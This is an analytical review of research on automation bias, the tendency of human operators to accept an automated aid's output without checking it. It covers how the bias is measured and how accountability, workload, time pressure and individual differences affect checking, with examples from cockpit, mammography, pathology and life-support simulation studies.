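# How Accountability, Criticality, Workload, Time Pressure and Individual Differences Shape Automation Bias

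## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is a pattern of error in people who work with automated aids, such as cockpit alerting systems or diagnostic software. They rely on what the aid reports, or on the fact that it reports nothing, instead of checking for themselves. In a typical case, a simulator trial from the 1990s, pilots flew with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. When the alerting system announced a fire that did not exist, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

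The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term, defined automation bias as a tendency to use an aid's signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In a later paper on pilots, Mosier and colleagues used the term for the resulting errors instead. The choice of definition affects what gets counted, because a doctor who accepts every software suggestion unread shows the tendency in every case but makes errors only when the software is wrong. It seems better to keep the term for the tendency, meaning the use of an automated aid's output, or the lack of any, in place of seeking and weighing evidence that was within reach.

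The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot on autopilot overlooks a slow drift in altitude that shows on the altimeter but sets off no alarm. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as the pilots did with their healthy engine.

The concept of automation bias assumes that evidence contradicting the aid was available to the operator. Without such evidence, the operator may still make a mistake, but has not neglected or overridden anything. It is harder to define what counts as available when the operator has too much to do.

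### Neighbouring ideas

That condition separates automation bias from sensible reliance that turns out badly. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, imagine two pilots who follow the same faulty navigation instruction. One can see flight instruments that contradict it, and the other has no information to check it against. The outcome is the same, but only the first pilot may be showing automation bias. They also grant that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at a task that people cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time. An aid that is right 99 times in 100 will still sometimes mislead someone who was right to rely on it, and in hindsight that person looks much like someone who was careless.

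Complacency is more closely related to automation bias. It means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, though what that standard should be is a separate question. Complacency describes how someone supervises a system over time, so it can last a whole shift without causing an error if nothing fails. If something fails and no alarm sounds, a complacent operator will probably make an omission error, so the two concepts overlap in that case. Complacency explains commission errors less well, because a person can watch the instruments closely and still follow bad advice.

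In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, or relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 article, traces both omission and commission errors to misuse, which makes automation bias one form of it. Disuse is the opposite, when operators leave a system unused because they underestimate its reliability. Researchers have recently studied a similar tendency called algorithm aversion. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people who must work alongside it, so an error that looks like an operator's misuse may have begun with how someone else arranged the job.

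### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how the operator treats evidence that contradicts the aid. In weak automation bias the operator never consults this evidence, while in strong automation bias the operator attends to it but follows the aid anyway. They describe the moral difference between the two as one between negligence and deference. They connect weak bias with an explanation Skitka and Mosier favoured, that people rely on the aid to save mental effort. Strong bias fits better with excessive trust, where the operator gives the aid more authority than the instruments or their own judgment.

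Strong bias is harder to accept as a real bias than weak bias, because a person who doubts their own reading and trusts a good system may simply be reasoning well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system has data on too few such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because it has usually been right. The officer's low confidence does not excuse this deference, because they had a specific reason to discount the system in this case.

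I would put the point more narrowly: the example works because of that specific reason.

 Take it away, and an unsure officer who follows a system with a good record is hard to fault.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, comes nearer to showing strong bias, because advice labelled as coming from an AI led many participants to act against their own conclusions from the evidence. Participants in a trust game judged from a partner's past choices whether that partner would cooperate, and some then received advice. Among those who had judged the partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

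### Error rates against an unaided baseline

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to count the errors people make when an automated aid fails and compare them with the errors people make without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick did this with a laboratory flight task in a study published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

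Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and other buttons when a gauge's needle entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

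Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided group followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aided group estimated the aid's reliability at only about 81% on average, when it was 94% reliable in announcing events.

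The comparison with participants who had no aid makes the omission figure strong evidence. Everyone faced the same six events on the same screen, so neither the difficulty of the events nor general carelessness among students can explain a gap of that size. The 65% commission figure has no such comparison, because participants without the aid never received a false instruction, and Skitka presents it as descriptive. Both percentages are rates per failure of the aid, so they do not measure how often errors would occur with an aid that failed once in a thousand events.

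Overall accuracy would not have shown any of this. The aided group responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events and the unaided group to 83.68, because the aid helped on the 88 events it handled properly. For this reason, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 paper, recommends comparing the person and automation together with both the person alone and the automation alone. The aid alone was right on 88 events, so the aided group did hardly better than the aid, even though the group also had gauges that were never wrong.

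Comparing people who use automation with people who don't can reduce the estimated effect of automation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down an engine that was not on fire, but so did 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist. Without the traditional-checklist group, automation would seem to have caused all the shutdowns in the automated-checklist group.

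*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied software that marks possible signs of cancer on breast X-rays. The researchers gave 20 film readers 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cases so that the software had missed an unusually large share of the cancers. Nine cancers had no marks, and readers correctly decided to recall the woman for further tests in only 21% of their decisions on those nine.

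That number alone proves little, since a cancer that software cannot find may also be hard for people to find. So Alberdi and colleagues showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software, and 46% of their decisions on the unmarked cancers were correct. More than half of the misses would probably have happened anyway, but the aid might account for the fall from 46% to 21%. Experienced readers later helped identify six cancers in the set that were probably invisible on the films. With those removed, 54% of decisions on the unmarked cancers were correct without the aid and 33% with it.

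Even in this comparison, readers were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, because the researchers planned the second study only after the surprising result of the first. The readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (81% against 90%). That difference was not statistically significant, but correct marks should have increased recalls, so the aided readers may have been somewhat more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap was much larger for unmarked cancers (25 percentage points against 9), so reluctance is unlikely to explain all of it. The most likely explanation is still that the missing marks affected readers, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

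The researchers themselves raise a further difficulty. The software marked so many healthy areas that the absence of a mark was informative, and readers had learned this in an earlier trial where the software missed a smaller share of cancers. It was therefore reasonable to find an unmarked film reassuring. Relying on that reassurance becomes automation bias to the extent that it replaces a proper look at the film.

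### Overturned answers

A baseline of this kind compares groups, but researchers can also detect the bias in a single decision by asking participants for an answer before and after they see the advice. When wrong advice leads a participant to abandon a correct first answer, researchers call this a negative consultation.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from an AI system. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because direct DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, in which the AI's advice turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. In another 29, the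 advice turned a wrong first answer into a correct one.

The 7% figure understates how often negative consultations occurred when they were possible, because its denominator also includes estimates on which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The measure also uses a sharp threshold, so a move from 26% to 24% can count as an overturned judgment while a move from 60% to 30% does not.

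A more serious problem is that people change their minds even without advice. In the breast-screening trial that preceded their own work, Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% of readers' decisions differed between two readings of the same case, one with the software and one without. They could not exclude random variation as the cause. The pathologists made their two estimates two weeks apart, and no comparison group made both estimates without the AI. If the AI's prediction fell on the wrong side of 25%, any expert whose estimate drifted to that side by chance would have counted as following it. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 cases as a close match for strong automation bias, arguing that the experts had already formed correct judgments of their own. Some of the 38 probably are, but an expert who no longer remembers the first estimate has not overridden it, and the count does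 not distinguish forgotten estimates from overridden ones.

Asking participants for a first answer also changes what a study can detect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, counts a switch to incorrect AI advice as automation bias. Its participants always received the advice before they could correct anything, so the design could not reveal omission errors. Counting negative consultations also misses these errors when the aid fails by giving no advice. It may also understate weak bias, because people who have just worked out an answer have already examined information that an ordinary user might skip.

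### Records of checking

Verification means checking an aid's output against independent evidence before acting on it. Researchers can record it directly by logging which screens a person opens or where the person looks. This measure is closest to the definition of automation bias because it can detect a failure to look even when the aid was right.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues with 120 final-year medical students, illustrates why it helps to record what participants look up as well as their errors. Compared with prescribing without an aid, correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. These figures show that the aid influenced the students, but not how. The students made commission errors partly because they had looked up less of the information that could have exposed the incorrect alerts, which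 points to weak bias.

A log can show that someone opened a page or looked at a gauge, but not whether they took in the information. A pilot can look straight at a normal temperature reading and fail to register that it contradicts the fire alarm, and a log would record that as verification. If the pilot then shuts the engine down, the log would suggest strong bias even though the pilot had only glanced inattentively at the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010 that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the contradicting information too little weight or fail to process it at all. Asking people afterwards seems unlikely to help much, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine later explained why one should not do so.

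### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI predicts 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which the weight averaged about 0.3, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI in which it averaged about 0.54. Moving halfway is reasonable when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, so neither figure alone is a sign of bias.

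The formula breaks down if the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also becomes erratic when the two are close. With a first estimate of 30 and advice of 32, a final answer of 40 gives a weight of 5. Some researchers cut off values below 0 or above 1, which may hide the true size of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version as well, which divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but at a price, as these values for a first estimate of 30 and advice of 50 show:

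| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Someone who moves away from the advice can get the same normalised score as someone who moves a little towards it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from both the expert's initial estimate and the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction carried almost as much weight as the initial estimate.

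Weight of advice measures how far people move towards the AI's answer, without taking the right answer into account. If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of cells are tumour cells, then moves to 40% after the AI suggests 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0.5 whether the true share is 50%, and the move improved the estimate, or 20%, and the move made it worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this criticism of both weight of advice and the simpler "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. To show whether reliance was appropriate, researchers have to measure it separately for good and bad advice. Otherwise, a condition that raises the weight of advice might be making people more biased, or it might be making them better at using a good tool.

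### Where the five factors come from

Jovchevski and colleagues list accountability, criticality, workload, time and individual differences as task-related factors, crediting them to Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review in *Human Factors*, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. The review treats task context as one source of both complacency and automation bias, but its abstract supports some of the five factors more than others.

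Workload has the strongest support of these factors in the abstract, which ties complacency to multiple-task load, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Extending this finding from complacency to automation bias depends on the reviewers' argument that the two share attentional causes. The abstract reports both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts, which suggests that experience does not reliably protect against either. It also lists personal characteristics separately from situational ones, so calling individual differences a task-related factor is a little odd.

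The abstract mentions that bias affects teams as well as individuals, but it does not mention accountability, perceived criticality or time constraints. The central experiment on accountability is one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. The five-item list is best read as Jovchevski and colleagues' own selection from a larger literature, and the evidence for each item has to come from the experiments on it.

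## How much checking is enough

Each of the five factors might change how often an operator checks an aid. We can call a drop in checking a bias only if we know how much checking would have been adequate, and accident reports often leave that out. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that British rail investigators looked at track-worker accidents and near misses going back to 2005 and classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. In one near miss from 2015, a team walked back from a job while trains were still running, because an earlier walk had gone without incident. The team agreed that complacency had played a part, and they may well have been right, but a near miss does not by itself show how much caution would have been enough.

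### Moray and Inagaki's argument

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, objected to calling operators' behaviour complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to do so is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Their argument, which Moray took up again in 2003, starts from the limits of attention. An operator can take in only a little at a time and cannot concentrate fully for hours. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, even call perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. Time spent looking at one display is therefore time away from the others, so the operator has to decide how often to check each one.

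The next premise is that operators should check a display about as often as it is likely to show something new. A constantly changing gauge needs frequent checks, while an automated system that fails once a year needs very few. A rational operator will therefore rarely check reliable automation, and some failures will start and do harm between checks. If an operator glances at a display every 10 seconds and each fault shows for four seconds, the operator will miss about 60% of the faults, even if that is the right rate of checking given everything else there is to watch.

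A missed failure does not prove that the operator checked too little, because an operator who looks at the optimal rate can still miss one. To prove it, one has to compare how often the operator looked with that optimum. Moray and Inagaki reserved "complacent" for operators who look less often than the optimum, even if they happen to catch the failure. They called operators who look more often "sceptical", and those who get it about right "eutactic", meaning well calibrated.

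Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) reached a similar conclusion about rare events in general. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, they asked why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They modelled agents who plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. The agents are unprepared for an event when it is improbable, when the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and when each agent's best action moves in the same direction as the others' actions. The first two conditions fit the failure of a reliable aid fairly well, since the usual response is to accept its advice and the right response when it fails is to reject it.

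The argument shows that a rational operator could miss failures, but operators who miss them are not necessarily rational. Clarke and Hunt (2015) asked people to choose between splitting their attention across two equally likely tasks and concentrating on one. Splitting is best when the tasks are easy, and concentrating is best once they become too hard to do together. In target detection, throwing and memory tasks, no participant switched strategy at the right point, and most did not adjust to difficulty at all. These tasks differ greatly from control-room work, but anyone who defends an operator's low rate of checking as optimal still has to establish what the optimal rate is.

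### Finding the optimum

Moray and Inagaki proposed using the sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering, to calculate how often an observer should check. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, sampling it 2W times per second is enough to reconstruct it. For a gauge whose fastest full cycle takes 20 seconds, W is 0.05, so the observer needs to look every 10 seconds, and looking more often adds no information.

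In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey replied that this standard is hard to apply in practice and ignores both the drawbacks and the value of looking. Diagnostic aids illustrate the practical difficulty. An aid that issues one diagnosis per fault has no fluctuating signal to measure, and a sudden sensor failure exceeds the frequency limit that the theorem requires. The objection about value seems more damaging. The theorem requires the same number of looks at two gauges that fluctuate at the same speed, even if one measures the pressure in a reactor and the other the temperature of a refrigerator.

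Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention and compared the lowest-cost strategy with data from earlier participants. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored at a higher cost than necessary. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, however, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency.

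That trend counts against the usual account, in which people come to trust the automation and monitor it less. It is weaker evidence that these people were never complacent, because someone can start by checking badly and improve without ever checking well. The model's best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, which is awkward for Moray's argument, because Moray and Inagaki expected a rational operator to look less often as reliability rises. The optimum evidently depends a good deal on how one sets up the problem.

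### A rule for one decision

For a single piece of advice, a simple expected-value rule brings out what is at stake. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Checking is worthwhile when

chance the advice is wrong × chance a check reveals the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check reveals 90% of its errors, and catching an error avoids a loss of 1,000. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18, so the operator should check if doing so costs 10 but not if it costs 25. An operator who rightly skips the check will still follow wrong advice in one case out of 50, and an investigator will usually find that the evidence was there and nobody looked at it.

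The five factors affect different terms of the rule. Each row of this table changes one term and keeps the others at the values above. A check costs 10 unless otherwise stated.

| Factor | Term it moves | Example | Value of a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Loss, as the operator feels it | Rises from 300 to 1,000 | From 5.4 to 18 | Starts checking |
| Perceived criticality | Loss, as the operator believes it to be | Falls from 1,000 to 200 | From 18 to 3.6 | Stops checking |
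| Workload | Cost, because other work has to wait | Rises from 10 to 25 | Stays at 18 | Stops checking |
| Time pressure | Chance that a hurried check reveals the error | Falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | From 18 to 8 | Stops checking |
| Individual differences | Any term; here, trust lowers the believed chance of error | Falls from 0.02 to 0.005 | From 18 to 4.5 | Stops checking |

A factor can have more than one effect. Time pressure also makes checking more burdensome, and a heavy workload can make people check more hastily, so they are less likely to find anything. Experience may make checking easier and more effective.

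Workload and time pressure can change how much time and effort a check actually takes, or how much it achieves. An operator who responds by skipping some checks is adjusting rationally, at least as long as the skipped checks are not worth the time and effort they would take. Someone who drops every check as soon as the work piles up is also skipping checks that are worth making. Trust and perceived criticality affect checking through the operator's beliefs, so a change in checking is only as reasonable as the belief behind it. If the aid really is wrong 2% of the time, the trusting operator in the table is over-relying on it.

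Accountability is harder to classify. An operator who bears little of the loss from a mistake may be acting in their own interest by not checking, while a patient or passenger bears the rest. Making the operator answer for the outcome brings their own loss closer to the total loss. On this reading, the operator who didn't check reasoned correctly but counted only their own losses. Accountability can also discourage checking, for instance if a manager asks an operator to justify delays but never mistakes.

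An aid's error rate is also hard to judge from experience, because failures are rare. An aid that is wrong 2% of the time will give 18 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time, and one that is wrong 10% of the time will do so about 15% of the time. After such a run, an operator has good reason to think the aid is decent but very little basis for telling whether its error rate is 2% or 10%.

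The rule also exposes a gap in the definition of automation bias as using an aid's output in place of evidence within reach. Read literally, the definition includes an operator who sensibly skips a check at a cost of 25. Either automation bias is sometimes the right policy, or evidence counts as within reach only when it is worth checking. The second reading fits the word "bias" better, but it means that nobody can identify the bias without estimating costs.

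### The life-support experiments

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin instead used a task in which they could list exactly what an operator had to look at to verify each piece of advice. In the simulation, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervise the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits. When something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The participant then sends a repair order.

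The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each stays visible for only 10 seconds, and the software logs every click. Verifying a simple diagnosis takes two readings, and harder ones take three or four. The hardest take two readings plus two interventions in the system to rule out a rival explanation. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random, so checking takes attention away from these tasks.

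In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first study to score checking in this way. They examined whether exposing trainees to rare failures of the aid would help. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a false diagnosis. These participants had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them adequately, a tendency that was stronger among people who had never experienced a failure of the aid. The evidence at that stage pointed mostly to weak automation bias.

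A follow-up study with 24 participants was less encouraging about training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some trainees experience faults that triggered no alarm, and only told others that failures might occur. Trainees who experienced missed alarms monitored the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors. The experience did not change how well they verified diagnoses or how often they made commission errors, and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the pattern would make sense under the expected-value rule, because a missed alarm is evidence about the alarms and much weaker evidence about the diagnoses. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) point out that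 earlier comparisons of missing and incorrect advice had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it.

Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 56 engineering students, who completed a long training session and had to pass a test before taking part. One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups each had a different aid, which gave a diagnosis only, a diagnosis with recommended actions, or a diagnosis followed by automatic repair once the participant confirmed it. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

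During the 18 correct diagnoses, participants checked an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings and interventions. They checked 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which took the most work to check and where the group with automatic repair tended to leave out the extra interventions. Over time, participants also looked at fewer readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, which the researchers interpret as a sensible way to save effort.

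The standard in these experiments is complete verification, which is stricter than Moray's optimum. Manzey and colleagues borrow the word "eutactic" for it, but they drew their list of necessary readings from an analysis of the task, without considering how much time and effort a check takes or how often the aid fails. A participant who skipped one reading in 15 fell short of the standard but might still have balanced effort against risk well. Participants who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have been right 18 times out of 19, or about 95%, while the group without an aid averaged about 91% over the same part of the session. The standard is easier to defend as a measure of whether people did what they had agreed to do, because the researchers had instructed participants to check. In many jobs, an employer or a court would ask about the same thing.

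### Looking but not seeing

When the aid finally gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided participants followed it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The logs showed that participants who rejected the false diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Those who accepted it had spent no longer than usual, as though they had noticed nothing odd. However, the longer looks may have been a result of spotting the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues considered the data inconclusive and designed a second experiment to find out what people had taken in.

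In this experiment, 88 students used the aid with automatic repair. It failed after either five or 20 correct diagnoses, and half the students had also seen it fail at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to one another.

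Eleven people accepted the false diagnosis. Six had not looked at everything necessary. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew all the contradicting information and still followed the aid, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

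Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who made the error had looked at all the necessary data. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. They tested very few people's memory, and only after the decision. Someone who had just confirmed a diagnosis might misremember a reading so that it fits. Expectation might also have affected how people perceived the reading when they saw it. The researchers think this unlikely because the participants were well trained and the readings were unambiguous, but three people all "remembered" the value the aid's diagnosis implied, which looks as if they saw what they expected. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that strong automation bias, in the sense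 of knowingly overruling the evidence, was uncommon in this task.

This is a problem for any standard that counts looks. By such a standard, 11 of the 18 people who erred in the first experiment had done enough, and Moray and Inagaki's test would give no reason to call them complacent. The expected-value rule has a similar problem because it depends on the chance that a check reveals the error. The illustration sets that chance at 0.9, as if it depended only on the evidence. For someone who opens a reading without taking it in, the chance is close to zero, so the check takes time with almost no benefit. The operator would also find it hard to tell that a check was inattentive, since it leads to the same conclusion as an attentive check that finds nothing wrong.

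The economic model might explain checking without attention if attention is a further choice and the check serves some purpose besides finding something. Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, describe being more vigilant as a kind of "internal" action, which a person can take or withhold depending on what it brings. An operator might then limit attention in the same way as clicks. But the clicks are useful only with attention, so an operator who thought a check not worth making would do better to skip it, unless they had another reason to look, such as obeying an instruction to check. The participants had been given such an instruction, so some of them may have kept up the routine after they had stopped expecting to find anything.

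Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept the false diagnosis (2 of 44, against 9 of the 44 who had not). They also checked more of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly (97.4% against 92.0%). Some of this is consistent with the rule, since a failure is good evidence that the aid is less reliable than it seemed. But the students' trust slowly recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed nearly as high. If people checked according to their current estimate of the aid's reliability, their checking would be expected to fall again as trust returned.

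The rule can also lead to bad decisions if one treats the quality of checking as fixed. If inattention cuts the chance of spotting an error from 0.9 to 0.3, the value of the check in the example falls from 18 to 6, below its cost of 10. Under the rule, the operator should then stop checking, even though checking attentively would restore the value to 18.

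## Accountability for the result

Operators have little reason to look for an aid's mistakes if missing one has few consequences for them, so the obvious remedy is to hold them accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, lists accountability among the conditions that appear to change how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. That caution is warranted, partly because researchers have used "accountability" to mean several different things.

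### Duty, justification, sanction and feeling

A hospital pharmacist who approves prescriptions that software has already screened may have a formal duty, set out in her job description, to catch errors that the software misses. She may also be accountable in the strict sense, which means she expects to have to justify her conduct or results to someone, such as a supervisor who asks why she approved a particular prescription. She may be liable to sanction, such as losing her licence if a patient comes to harm. Finally, she may have felt responsibility, which means she feels responsible for the patient's safety whatever her contract says.

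Any of these can exist without the others. A person can have a duty that nobody ever follows up on, and a reviewer can ask searching questions without having any power to punish. In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a preparedness to account for what one did.

Different forms of accountability should affect checking differently. A formal duty should change little by itself, because it doesn't alter what a pharmacist knows about the software or what she stands to lose. If she expects questions, she should check whatever she thinks they will be about. The threat of a sanction should make her avoid whatever gets punished, which may not include approving the software's output without checking it. Only feeling responsible should keep her checking when nobody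 will find out whether she did.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows that people in the same role can feel different degrees of responsibility for the result. In its experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. Participants could always reject all the available actions. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Until then, the AI had never removed the right action, so the experiment could not show whether people who feel less responsible also miss more of an aid's mistakes.

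### Answering for results or for reasons

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran experiments on people who expected to justify their views. As Wilkins summarises them, these people gave less weight to what they learned first and were less inclined to explain a person's behaviour by character while ignoring the situation. But when they expected to face someone who disagreed with them, some thought about the issue in more complex ways, while others shifted their position, which takes much less thought.

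Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this literature in 1999 and concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience cares more about how people reached the decision than about any particular outcome. Wilkins points out that an audience with unknown views is unusual at work, where people tend to know what their managers want. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite an auditing study in which subordinates who knew their supervisor's preference were more likely to supply evidence consistent with it.

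People under outcome accountability answer for how things turned out, while people under process accountability answer for how they decided, including what they checked. The distinction matters a great deal when an aid is reliable, because most unchecked decisions then turn out well. Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, and two operators make no mistakes of their own. One accepts everything and has an error-free record over ten cases about 82% of the time. The other catches nine in ten of the aid's errors and has an error-free record about 98% of the time. A manager who sees only the results of ten cases usually can't tell the two operators apart, but could do so immediately from a log of what each of them opened.

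Outcome accountability should therefore encourage checking mainly where failures are common, or where a single failure would be so conspicuous that the operator dreads it. Process accountability should encourage checking more directly. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) cites two studies from the mid-1990s in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they made a decision, but not when they were accountable for its outcome. But an operator who must show that they opened every reading can do so without taking anything in. Some participants in Manzey's life-support experiments did this even without pressure to justify themselves.

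### Accountable for accuracy, or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the central experiment on accountability and automation bias in 2000. They gave 181 non-pilots a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, much like the task in their 1999 study. One group was not accountable for its performance. The other four were each accountable for a different measure: overall performance, accuracy, response speed, or tracking, which meant keeping their own symbol on the moving target.

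Participants held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors than the non-accountable group and verified the aid's output more, while those held accountable for speed or tracking showed no such improvement. This kind of task left plenty of room to improve, judging by how often aided students in the 1999 study missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions.

This suggests that people who are held accountable don't become more careful in general, but seem to put their effort into what they expect to be asked about. Tracking needed almost constant attention, so participants determined to do it well had to take that attention from the gauges and the map. A hospital that asks its radiologists only about turnaround times should probably expect them to focus on speed at the expense of other parts of their work.

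It also raises the question of whether accountability caused the result at all. A participant who hears that she will have to answer for accuracy learns both that she must explain herself and that accuracy is what the experimenters care about. The latter alone might have been enough, because people often try harder at a task when they have a specific goal, even if no interview follows.

The four accountable groups all expected to answer for something and differed only in their goal, so the differences among them are evidence about goals rather than accountability. The accuracy group differed from the non-accountable group in both accountability and goal, so comparing those two groups cannot separate the effects. The best evidence for an effect of accountability itself comes from the overall-performance group, because "do well overall" tells participants little that they would not have assumed.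 A cleaner test would give some participants an accuracy goal and no interview, and others an interview with no stated goal.

Kupfer and colleagues report, however, that Skitka's team found responsibility hard to manipulate in a laboratory because participants expect to be evaluated anyway. If the non-accountable participants already felt watched, the experiment would understate how much accountability matters for operators who don't expect to be questioned.

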